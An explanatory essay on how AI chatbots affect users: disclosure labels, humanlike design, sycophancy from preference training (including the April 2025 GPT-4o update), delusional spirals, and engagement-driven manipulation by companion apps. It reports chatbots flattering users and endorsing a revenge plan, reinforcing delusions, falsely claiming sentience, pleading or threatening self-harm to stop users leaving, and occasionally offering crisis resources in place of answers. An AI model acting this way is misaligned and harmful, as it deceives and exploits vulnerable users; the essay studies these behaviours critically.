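Mistaking a chatbot for a person can cause harm, but most users know they are talking to a chatbot, and knowing may not protect them from its influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

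People who saw no AI label moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Those who saw the label moved 13.1 points and felt just as warmly towards the chatbot. Those who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions moved only 6.3 points. At least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI, so they learned almost nothing new from the label.

The experiment was about politics, and people looking for comfort may react differently. If the result holds for them too, disclosing a companion app's conflict of interest, as Erickson proposes, might do more than an AI label. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr share the worry that people would get used to such notices.

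Users can also hold false beliefs that an AI label does not correct. Someone may know that a chatbot is software and still think that it cares about them, or that company staff are watching for signs of danger. Owen's chatbot claimed to have seen many people in Owen's situation, which was false no matter how clearly the app identified itself as AI.

Some harms don't depend on a false belief. A user may know that a companion's sadness is generated text and still cut short an evening with friends to avoid reading it. Feeling for something unreal isn't always bad, since readers weep over characters in novels and nobody accuses the novelist of deceiving or harming them. But a companion adapts its replies to one person for as long as that person keeps writing, while a novel is the same for every reader and ends.

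### Whether reminders help

New York and California require some companion chatbots to remind users that they are not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* (2026) reports on an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such reminders may be useless or even harmful. People who have relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbots aren't human, and they become attached anyway. Knowing this may even encourage attachment, because many people confide in a chatbot since it won't judge them or repeat their secrets to people they know, and confiding makes people feel closer.

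The two researchers also fear that reminders could distress isolated people by repeatedly telling them that the one thing that makes them feel supported is not a person. They think that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder might add to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its reality. They base these concerns on attachment research and don't report a trial of reminders, so how often such harm occurs is unknown. They want researchers to find out when reminders help and when chatbots should pause them.

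Freire and colleagues describe three ways to break the illusion that the philosopher Jonathan Birch has discussed. An app could explain what it is before the first long conversation, have the character step out of its role from time to time, or regularly invite users to adjust the character's personality, as players do in role-playing games. Adjusting the settings shows users that people made the character, and is gentler than showing them a notice when they are having a bad night. But customising a chatbot can itself lead users to trust it without good reason, as Volpato and colleagues feared.

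Reminders do little for someone in danger, however well a company words them. *When Compliance Is Not Safety*, an editorial on companion chatbots, argues that for a distressed adolescent awake late at night, for instance, safety depends on how the system responds, not on its notices.

### The case for humanlike cues

A warm, personal manner may make chatbots more comforting to people who seek emotional support from them. In five experiments described by *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, a companion chatbot eased loneliness more than an ordinary AI assistant, which helped only slightly. But a longer trial with 296 new university students found no such benefit, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. Students who texted a randomly chosen peer every day for two weeks became less lonely, while those who chatted with a supportive AI "friend"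 did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Companion chatbots may relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it over longer periods.

Humanlike cues might also help people stick with a treatment. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* cites research in which users formed a therapeutic alliance, the working bond between client and therapist, with psychotherapy chatbots. The bond resembled that in other forms of therapy and could strengthen over time. People who feel such a bond would plausibly do more of the treatment's exercises, but the bond alone doesn't prove that they do.

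*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of chatbots and mental health, reports that humanlike traits sometimes make people disclose less to a counselling chatbot. This weakens the argument that people open up more to a humanlike listener, and it fits Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's point that people confide in chatbots because chatbots are not human. Someone who is ashamed may prefer a listener that is obviously a machine. The review adds that users may feel rejected when a humanlike product malfunctions.

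Freire and colleagues accept that some humanlike cues make systems easier to use, but recommend avoiding those that imply more than the system's job requires. By that standard, a mental health tool can use friendly language but doesn't need an invented hometown or a story about past heartbreak.

### Chayn's restraint

In 2017 Chayn, a charity that supports survivors of gender-based violence, launched Little Window, a chatbot that helped people find information on the charity's website. The chatbot had a cat mascot, offered set options with little room for free text, and opened with a message that no human was running it.

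*Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors*, by Hussain and Spencer, Chayn's founder and its head of product, reports that the chat logs showed people ignoring the opening message and using Little Window as a crisis service. The chatbot often failed to understand them, which was likely to make someone in a panic feel worse. Chayn lacked the money and staff to keep improving it and took it down in 2020. Hussain and Spencer say "Don't do it" to anyone planning a chatbot for domestic violence support.

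Little Window is good evidence that people in distress can miss a clear notice. It is weaker evidence against humanlike design, because it had few humanlike cues and much of the trouble came from its poor understanding of language, a problem today's models have largely overcome.

In 2025 Chayn released Survivor AI, which uses a language model to draft letters asking online platforms to take down intimate images posted without consent. The tool does not hold conversations; the user chooses the platform and answers questions in a form, then receives an editable letter. Chayn consulted 70 survivors from more than 20 countries, according to Blum Dumontet (2026).

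In *Resisting Humanization*, Rossi, Huyskes and Jorgensen (2026) present the tool as a model of restraint. Its interface shows which steps involve a language model, and its only warmth comes from details such as calming colours. They argue that in work with traumatised people, designers should treat reduced emotional dependence as a success, even if the product seems less warm. Jorgensen helped develop Chayn's framework for building AI. The paper reports no results for survivors who used the tool.

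Chayn also gave up less by showing restraint than most companies would. A letter doesn't need a personality, and survivors who want to talk can message Chayn's trained staff. A general-purpose assistant can't switch to a form when someone writes about a death in the family, but its developers can still train it to respond kindly without claiming to have lost someone too.

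## Empathy and sycophancy

A chatbot that never pretends to have lost a loved one can still do harm if it tries to be kind by agreeing with whatever an upset person believes. Suppose a woman writes that a close friend has forgotten her birthday for the third year in a row, this time after a reminder. She is crushed, she thinks the friend was careless, and she plans to take revenge by telling everyone about the friend's affair. A chatbot might reply in one of four ways.

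| Reply | What it does |
|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. That sounds like a miserable evening." | Expresses empathy: it conveys concern and an understanding of what she feels |
| "Most people would be hurt by that." | Validates a feeling: it treats the feeling as reasonable in the circumstances |
| "Forgetting after a reminder does seem careless." | Agrees with a belief |
| "She never deserved you. People should know what she's really like." | Flatters her and endorses a plan she may well regret |

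Only the last reply is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. A model can express empathy without feeling anything. Expressing sympathy or validating her hurt doesn't involve judging the friend. Calling the friend careless does, but her account supports that judgment. If she had mentioned that the friend was in hospital that week, calling the friend careless would be sycophantic.

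*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model correctly answers a neutral version of the question, which separates flattery from ignorance. This test doesn't work for quarrels, which have no answer key to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term *social sycophancy* for excessive affirmation of users' actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can flatter users in this way even while disagreeing with them, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

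### How preference training rewards agreement

Preference training usually has two stages. Developers first show raters pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. From these choices they train a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid turns a gap in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows.

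Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly, while subtracting a penalty for leaving the original model behind. They try to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the original model).

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets its weight. In the exact solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β).

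In one example, reply A validates a woman's plan for revenge, while reply B sympathises with her but questions the plan.

1. Raters prefer A 60% of the time.
2. The reward model therefore needs sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which gives a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.
3. The exact solution multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(0.41/β), which is the same as 1.5^(1/β).
4. At β = 0.1 this is 1.5^10, or about 58.

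If the original model was equally likely to give either reply, the new one validates the plan about 98% of the time. At β = 1, it would do so 60% of the time, as often as raters preferred that reply. A mild preference among raters can therefore lead the model to give the preferred reply almost every time, depending on the value of β, which raters never see.

The figure of 58 comes from an idealised calculation with only two possible replies, whereas a real model chooses among a vast number. The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the exact solution, which practical algorithms only approximate. It also uses a single reward, but companies combine several, some of which favour accuracy.

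Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia use the same solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. Their β is the inverse of the one here.) Roughly, sycophancy rises when agreeing replies are over-represented among the high-scoring replies that the original model could already produce. If the original model almost never goes along with a false belief, training has little to amplify. But under strong optimisation, a few flattering replies with extremely high scores can raise sycophancy even if candid replies score better on average. In their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common.

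### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a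 broad effect.

The update went through OpenAI's usual checks before release. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good. Safety tests focused mostly on malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Expert testers did not specifically flag sycophancy, but some said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the tests that informed launch decisions measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while and were researching emotional reliance.

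OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against good metrics and chose to launch, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions, or system prompt, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

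OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities. That choice may not reduce sycophancy, since users who enjoy flattery can choose a flattering personality.

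Both accounts come from OpenAI, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. It did not publish figures for how much more sycophantic the model had become, or results from retraining it without the thumbs signal. The incident is strong evidence that a plainly sycophantic model could pass the tests used at the time. It is plausible that the thumbs data helped cause the incident, and this fits the mathematics, but it remains OpenAI's judgement.

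### Training models to be warm

Models can also become more sycophantic without any preference data. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original on questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

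The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors, particularly when the researchers added a mistaken belief or a remark about the user's feelings to the question.

| What the question included | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 7.4 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
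| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's headline range of 10 to 30 points is well above the average for plain questions. In one example, the warm model sympathized and agreed with a user who felt down and thought the Earth was flat, while the original model politely corrected the mistake.

To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations but with cold, concise replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling models to be warm through a system prompt also raised errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training.

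*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen et al., 2026) disputes that conclusion. The researchers trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, once with warm rewrites and once with the original replies. Training on the original replies often harmed performance at least as much as training on the warm rewrites. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics, for instance, fell by 14 points with the original replies and rose by 2 with the warm ones. The researchers attribute most of the losses to a mismatch between chatty training data and the test questions.

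The cold models learned from the same conversations as the warm ones and lost little accuracy, which is evidence against this as a full explanation. Model size may account for much of the disagreement. The cold comparison used larger models, and small ones seem to lose abilities more easily in fine-tuning. The smallest model that Ibrahim and colleagues trained was the only one whose general knowledge suffered. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also can't show much decline, because their models gave the non-sycophantic answer only about 4% to 6% of the time before any training.

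Their own data also suggest that tone matters. They built a second training set to match the tests, with one version warm throughout and another warm only when giving emotional support. All three models scored lower on a test of honesty under pressure when every reply in training was warm. Limiting warmth to conversations that call for it is probably safer, even if the original study overstated the effect of warmth alone.

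Both studies used questions with known answers, which people seeking comfort don't often ask. When they do, a model can also fail by being too cautious. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to medical reasoning questions, one Llama model's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of answering.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues studied the more typical case, in which someone wants advice about other people. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice, accounts of conflicts and statements about harmful acts, and counted how often the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or meant to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters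 to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted it, and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. In all three, the responses either endorsed the person's actions or disapproved of them.

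| Effect of the sycophantic version | Imagined dilemmas | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

Among people discussing their own conflicts, willingness to repair the relationship was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones. An exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person found a larger difference, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after the disapproving replies and 50% after the sycophantic ones. Participants still rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, a modest preference that training can amplify.

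One of the experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to people's judgements or intentions. Telling people they were right was about as persuasive in a flat tone as in a friendly one. So a company can't fix social sycophancy by making its chatbot sound less caring, and it can keep a caring tone while fixing the problem.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement, so they compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one. Part of the difference between the two may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologize. The researchers also couldn't tell how many participants in the live chats owed an apology, because they heard only the participants' side.

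*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did include a neutral comparison. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The earlier experiments measured different outcomes, so both sets of results can be true, but this one is evidence against Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that sycophancy works by narrowing people's focus to themselves. Another 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

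### Delusional spirals

Someone with a one-sided view of a quarrel usually hears the other side eventually, but a delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. In a *delusional spiral*, a user and a chatbot build up a delusion together over many messages.

The proposed mechanism is a feedback loop. A user mentions an unusual idea, perhaps that they have found a flaw in modern physics. The chatbot praises the idea and elaborates on it. The user grows more confident and returns with a bolder version, and the chatbot's next reply builds on the whole conversation, including its own praise. If the user is also spending less time with other people, fewer people have a chance to challenge the idea.

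*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Some came through a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 message categories and used a language model to apply them. The model agreed moderately with human readers.

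About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user went from supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics to trying to found a church. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and told one person that an idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP". They misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, although people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to write such messages.

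Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. But that count includes the 36.3% of messages that restated what the user had said to show understanding, which therapists do all the time. The claims of grand significance are much better evidence that the chatbots reinforced the users' beliefs.

People disagree about how much chatbots contribute to such cases. In November 2025, two legal groups brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused its users harms including delusions. A sceptic could answer that chatbots only supply the theme of a delusion. Delusions have long drawn on new technology, and a 1919 paper described a patient who believed in an "influencing machine" with invisible wires. Moore and colleagues favour a position in between, in which many people have passing delusional experiences that become serious when their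 surroundings reinforce them. They prefer the term "AI delusions" to the popular "AI psychosis" because psychosis is a wider condition that can include hallucinations and disorganised thought.

The logs support the view that chatbots can make delusions worse. Unlike the imaginary machine of 1919, these chatbots could reply, and they endorsed the beliefs and added to them. But every participant was included because of harm, and the researchers excluded logs without delusions, so the study has no comparison with people who said similar things to a chatbot and stayed well. It also can't show who would have become ill anyway. A review of psychiatrists' notes, which Moore and colleagues cite, found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but it can't show whether they would have become ill without one. Researchers would need to follow heavy users and similar non-users over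 time and count new cases to find out whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

### What has helped

The easiest remedy is to warn people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested this with 2,800 people, who each discussed a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI, and others saw a warning about sycophancy, with or without a description of its harms. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it swayed them.

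Instructions to the model work better, though they can make its replies cold. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 scenarios in which a simulated user presses a model over five messages. A judge model scores sycophancy separately from whether the replies acknowledge the user's feelings accurately and respect the user's choices. Some earlier tests counted any acknowledgement of the user's feelings against the model. Training a chatbot to pass one of those tests could produce replies that are factually correct but ignore the user's feelings.

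When Pulipaka and colleagues told eight recent models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell sharply in all of them, but the models more often failed to respond properly to users' feelings. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, these failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% of the relevant scenarios. In a third prompt, the researchers asked for firmness about facts and warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. On the four models that received it, sycophancy fell by about half or more, and at most two of 110 scenarios produced a failure to respond properly to feelings. This shows that a model can be both candid and kind, but the researchers wrote the prompt to do well on their own criteria, so the same wording might not work elsewhere.

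Changes to training are less certain. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would stop preference training from making a model more sycophantic, while changing the result as little as possible. The penalty would not remove sycophancy the model already had. Pulipaka and colleagues do not consider any training-stage fix established yet, and note that even carefully filtered data can produce sycophantic models.

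*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that correcting sycophancy may leave a model less able to change its position for good reasons. A chatbot that keeps defending the forgetful friend after the woman shows it a cruel message from that friend is no better an adviser than one that flatters. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for this failure and did not find it, even under the accuracy prompt, but they changed only the models' instructions, not their training.

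Newer models are still sycophantic. Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in GPT-5, which accounted for 11.8% of the conversations they analysed, but they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o. With ordinary instructions, the eight models in FIGS, all from 2026, failed between about a quarter and two thirds of the sycophancy scenarios. The researchers designed those scenarios to provoke failure and did not run them on 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use or progress since then. In FIGS, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, once the user had begun to pressure it.

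## Engagement and manipulation

Preference training rewards replies that users rate highly. *Engagement optimisation* (designing or training a product to increase time spent, messages sent or return visits) can reward replies that users dislike. For example, a user who has said goodnight may stay ten more minutes to calm a companion chatbot that claims to be hurt, and the company would record only the extra use.

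### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, influences people through reasons they can weigh for themselves. Coercion compels them, usually by force or threats. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes coercion as offering "irresistible incentives". Manipulation falls between the two, but not everything between them is manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of dressing up for a job interview, which involves neither argument nor threats and which few people would call manipulative.

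Most philosophical accounts treat manipulation as bypassing reason, trickery, or pressure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). One influential account defines it as hidden influence. That definition fits a chatbot with secret instructions to change someone's mind, but not guilt trips or nagging, which are usually obvious. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats covertness as common in manipulation but not essential to it.

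*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) defines a *dark pattern* as a deceptive or manipulative design choice that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. A familiar example is a cookie notice that takes one click to accept and several to decline. The paper includes unintended patterns in its definition, because a language model can produce a manipulative reply that no designer wrote.

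An AI can appeal to a user's feelings without being manipulative. "Your sister may be worried about you" could make a user feel guilty, but if the sister probably is worried, the guilt draws attention to a good reason to ring her. Three tests help distinguish such appeals from manipulative ones.

- **Does it bypass judgement?** A companion's "Please don't leave, I need you!" invites pity for a need that, on present evidence, doesn't exist. The feeling makes staying seem more important than it is.
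- **Does it exploit a vulnerability?** The same plea will probably have more force with someone who has told the companion that everybody leaves them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that lonely people with few social ties are at the highest risk.
- **Does it serve the provider against the user?** Manipulation can be well meant, as when a parent uses guilt to make a child take medicine. A plea that costs the user sleep and earns the company money has no such excuse.

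The first test matters most for deciding whether an appeal is manipulative, and the other two for deciding how bad it is. But the first test does not cover plain pressure, such as a character that sulks until the user gives in.

### How engagement becomes the target

XiaoIce has had over 660 million users, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026). Its developers measured its success by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a conversation ends. This measure is easy to collect, but it doesn't distinguish twenty turns of comfort from twenty turns of argument.

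Measuring success by session length can change a chatbot's replies without anyone deciding to manipulate users. Suppose a company tests two replies to "goodnight" on large groups of users. One wishes them a good night, while the other mentions something the chatbot has been meaning to tell them. If the second reply produces longer sessions and the company keeps the one that scores higher, the second becomes standard.

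The kind of engagement a company needs depends on how it earns money. An app funded by advertising earns more the longer people stay. An app with a flat subscription gains mainly when people keep renewing, since longer chats raise its computing costs without bringing in more revenue. An app that sells extra messages gains when free users reach their limit in the middle of a conversation they don't want to leave.

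Joshi and colleagues describe 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots, many with examples from current products. They report that Replika users earn rewards for logging in on consecutive days and can spend them on clothes or furniture for their companion. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers such as "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". Its reminder to take a break showed "keep chatting" as a large black button, while the option to stop was small text reading "This was helpful".

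Some companies also charge for intimacy. Replika sent one user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user couldn't open them, the companion suggested they might "upgrade to the pro version together" someday. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that companies time adverts to moments when users feel low, although people tell chatbots enough to make this possible. Their examples show that these patterns exist but not how common they are.

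### What companions do when users say goodbye

When a user says goodbye, the company knows they are about to leave. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that an app that makes money from engagement is "tempted to leverage" that moment.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They looked at three sets of conversations, and between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations in each set contained a farewell. The share was higher in longer conversations.

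The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two people classified the replies. PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.AI's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The often quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average across all six apps is 31%.

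Flourish shows that a companion app can let people end a conversation without pressing them to stay. It is weaker evidence that the business model explains why the apps differ. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and the characters' creators may have written some of them to be clingy. The audit also can't show whether the replies came from optimisation, developers' instructions or the models' earlier training.

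The researchers tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Tactic | Jessie's reply, in part | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after goodbye | Average seconds stayed |
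|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 |

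A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies in the audit, and the experiment didn't include it. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

All five messages increased engagement. The paper describes the largest rise as 14-fold, but in absolute terms it was about three messages and 82 seconds. Such small gains could still be worth a lot to a company with millions of users.

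Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five messages, but not why they stayed longer, which is consistent with people sending short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

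The experiment has two weaknesses. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less set on leaving than someone who needed to go. Also, "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation, while the other messages invite an answer. The researchers didn't test a friendly, harmless question, which might also have kept people for a while.

In another experiment, 1,160 people chatted for either five or 15 minutes before the goodbye. The "one more thing" message worked equally well after both. It made people more curious but no more inclined to continue for pleasure, which suggests that the extra time was not a sign of a better conversation. Fifteen minutes is very short compared with a relationship of several months. De Freitas predicts that pleas of distress will have more effect on attached users, who would be giving up a source of comfort and abandoning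 someone who seems to need care. If so, the experiments underestimate the effect of guilt.

The last experiment tested whether the replies could make companies lose users. Its 1,137 participants each read one reply and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the plea about neglect and 74 after the restraint, but only 43 after "one more thing".

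The most effective tactic was therefore also the least likely to drive users away. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting the tactic. That may be too strong, since participants rated the message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a later summary, adds that people who perceive an intent to manipulate are less likely to stay out of curiosity, so learning to recognise the tactic may offer some protection.

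### Trying to leave a relationship

Ending a relationship with an AI companion is harder to study than ending a chat. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun romantic relationships with AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. Ten relationships were continuing and six had ended. Six participants had formed their relationships with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

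Chen and Hiniker sort the features that participants described into three groups. Features in the first group create intimacy. For example, one AI companion proposed marriage, and another claimed to have eaten at a restaurant near where the user was travelling.

The second group makes users feel needed or gives them reasons to continue. When a student said he was tired of studying, his AI companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once life got better. Companions also ended their messages with follow-up questions, even at natural stopping points.

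The third group crosses users' boundaries through jealousy, unwanted sexual remarks and invented quarrels. One woman visiting her boyfriend received notifications asking why she was "with a person and not me right now". Another woman's companion blocked her when they argued. She used up her free messages winning him back and then had to pay for more.

Several participants described trying to leave their AI companions. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her wonder whether she should. When she logged in again years later, it told her it had missed her. A man who wanted to quit Kindroid went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. A third participant tried to break up with a possessive Character.AI companion, which threatened to kill itself. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to discourage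 her from trying another AI relationship.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. They call designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships *relationship-based deceptive patterns*. The interviews are good evidence that users meet such behaviour and find it hard to resist, but weaker evidence that companies designed it. A user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on someone in a novel who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the character's description. The study also can't show how often any of this happens, because it relied on 16 volunteers and chats they selected themselves.

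### Manipulation without a manipulator

If no employee wrote these pleas, a company might say that nobody manipulated anyone. One argument against this defence runs as follows.

1. Engagement optimisation favours whichever replies keep people talking, no matter why they work.
2. In emotional contexts, some replies keep people talking through pity, pressure or withheld information.
3. Optimisation will therefore tend to produce such replies, even if nobody asks for them.
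4. Influence is manipulative if it is there because it works, regardless of whether it gives people good reasons.
5. So optimising engagement in emotional contexts is manipulative, even if nobody intends it.

The first premise follows from the definition of optimisation, unless a company adds limits. The farewell experiments support the second, at least for goodbyes. The third is plausible because preference training amplifies flattery in a similar way, but the farewell studies did not test it directly, since they used finished products and their own scripted messages. A direct test would train one model for longer sessions, leave another without that training, and compare how the two say goodbye.

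Philosophers are most likely to dispute the fourth premise, which is close to Klenk's view that manipulators are indifferent to whether their influence reveals reasons. On that view, manipulation doesn't require an intention to manipulate. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) also doesn't require such an intention for AI, and cites an argument that even people can manipulate without being aware of it. A practical reason not to require intent is that a company could otherwise avoid the charge of manipulation by never reading what its optimised chatbot writes.

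But the premise is too broad. It also covers novelists who end chapters on cliffhangers to keep people reading, and their readers are glad of it. The conclusion is more convincing if it is limited to replies that work against something the user wants, such as going to bed. On this narrower view, optimising for engagement isn't always manipulative, but it is likely to produce manipulation unless the company checks for it. A company that knows about these replies and keeps rewarding them can no longer say that nobody intends them.

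### Long use that people value

Long use can be good for people. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, said that his companion helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Somebody who talks to a chatbot for two hours after a funeral may need all of that time. But other people stayed for "one more thing", so long use alone proves neither manipulation nor value.

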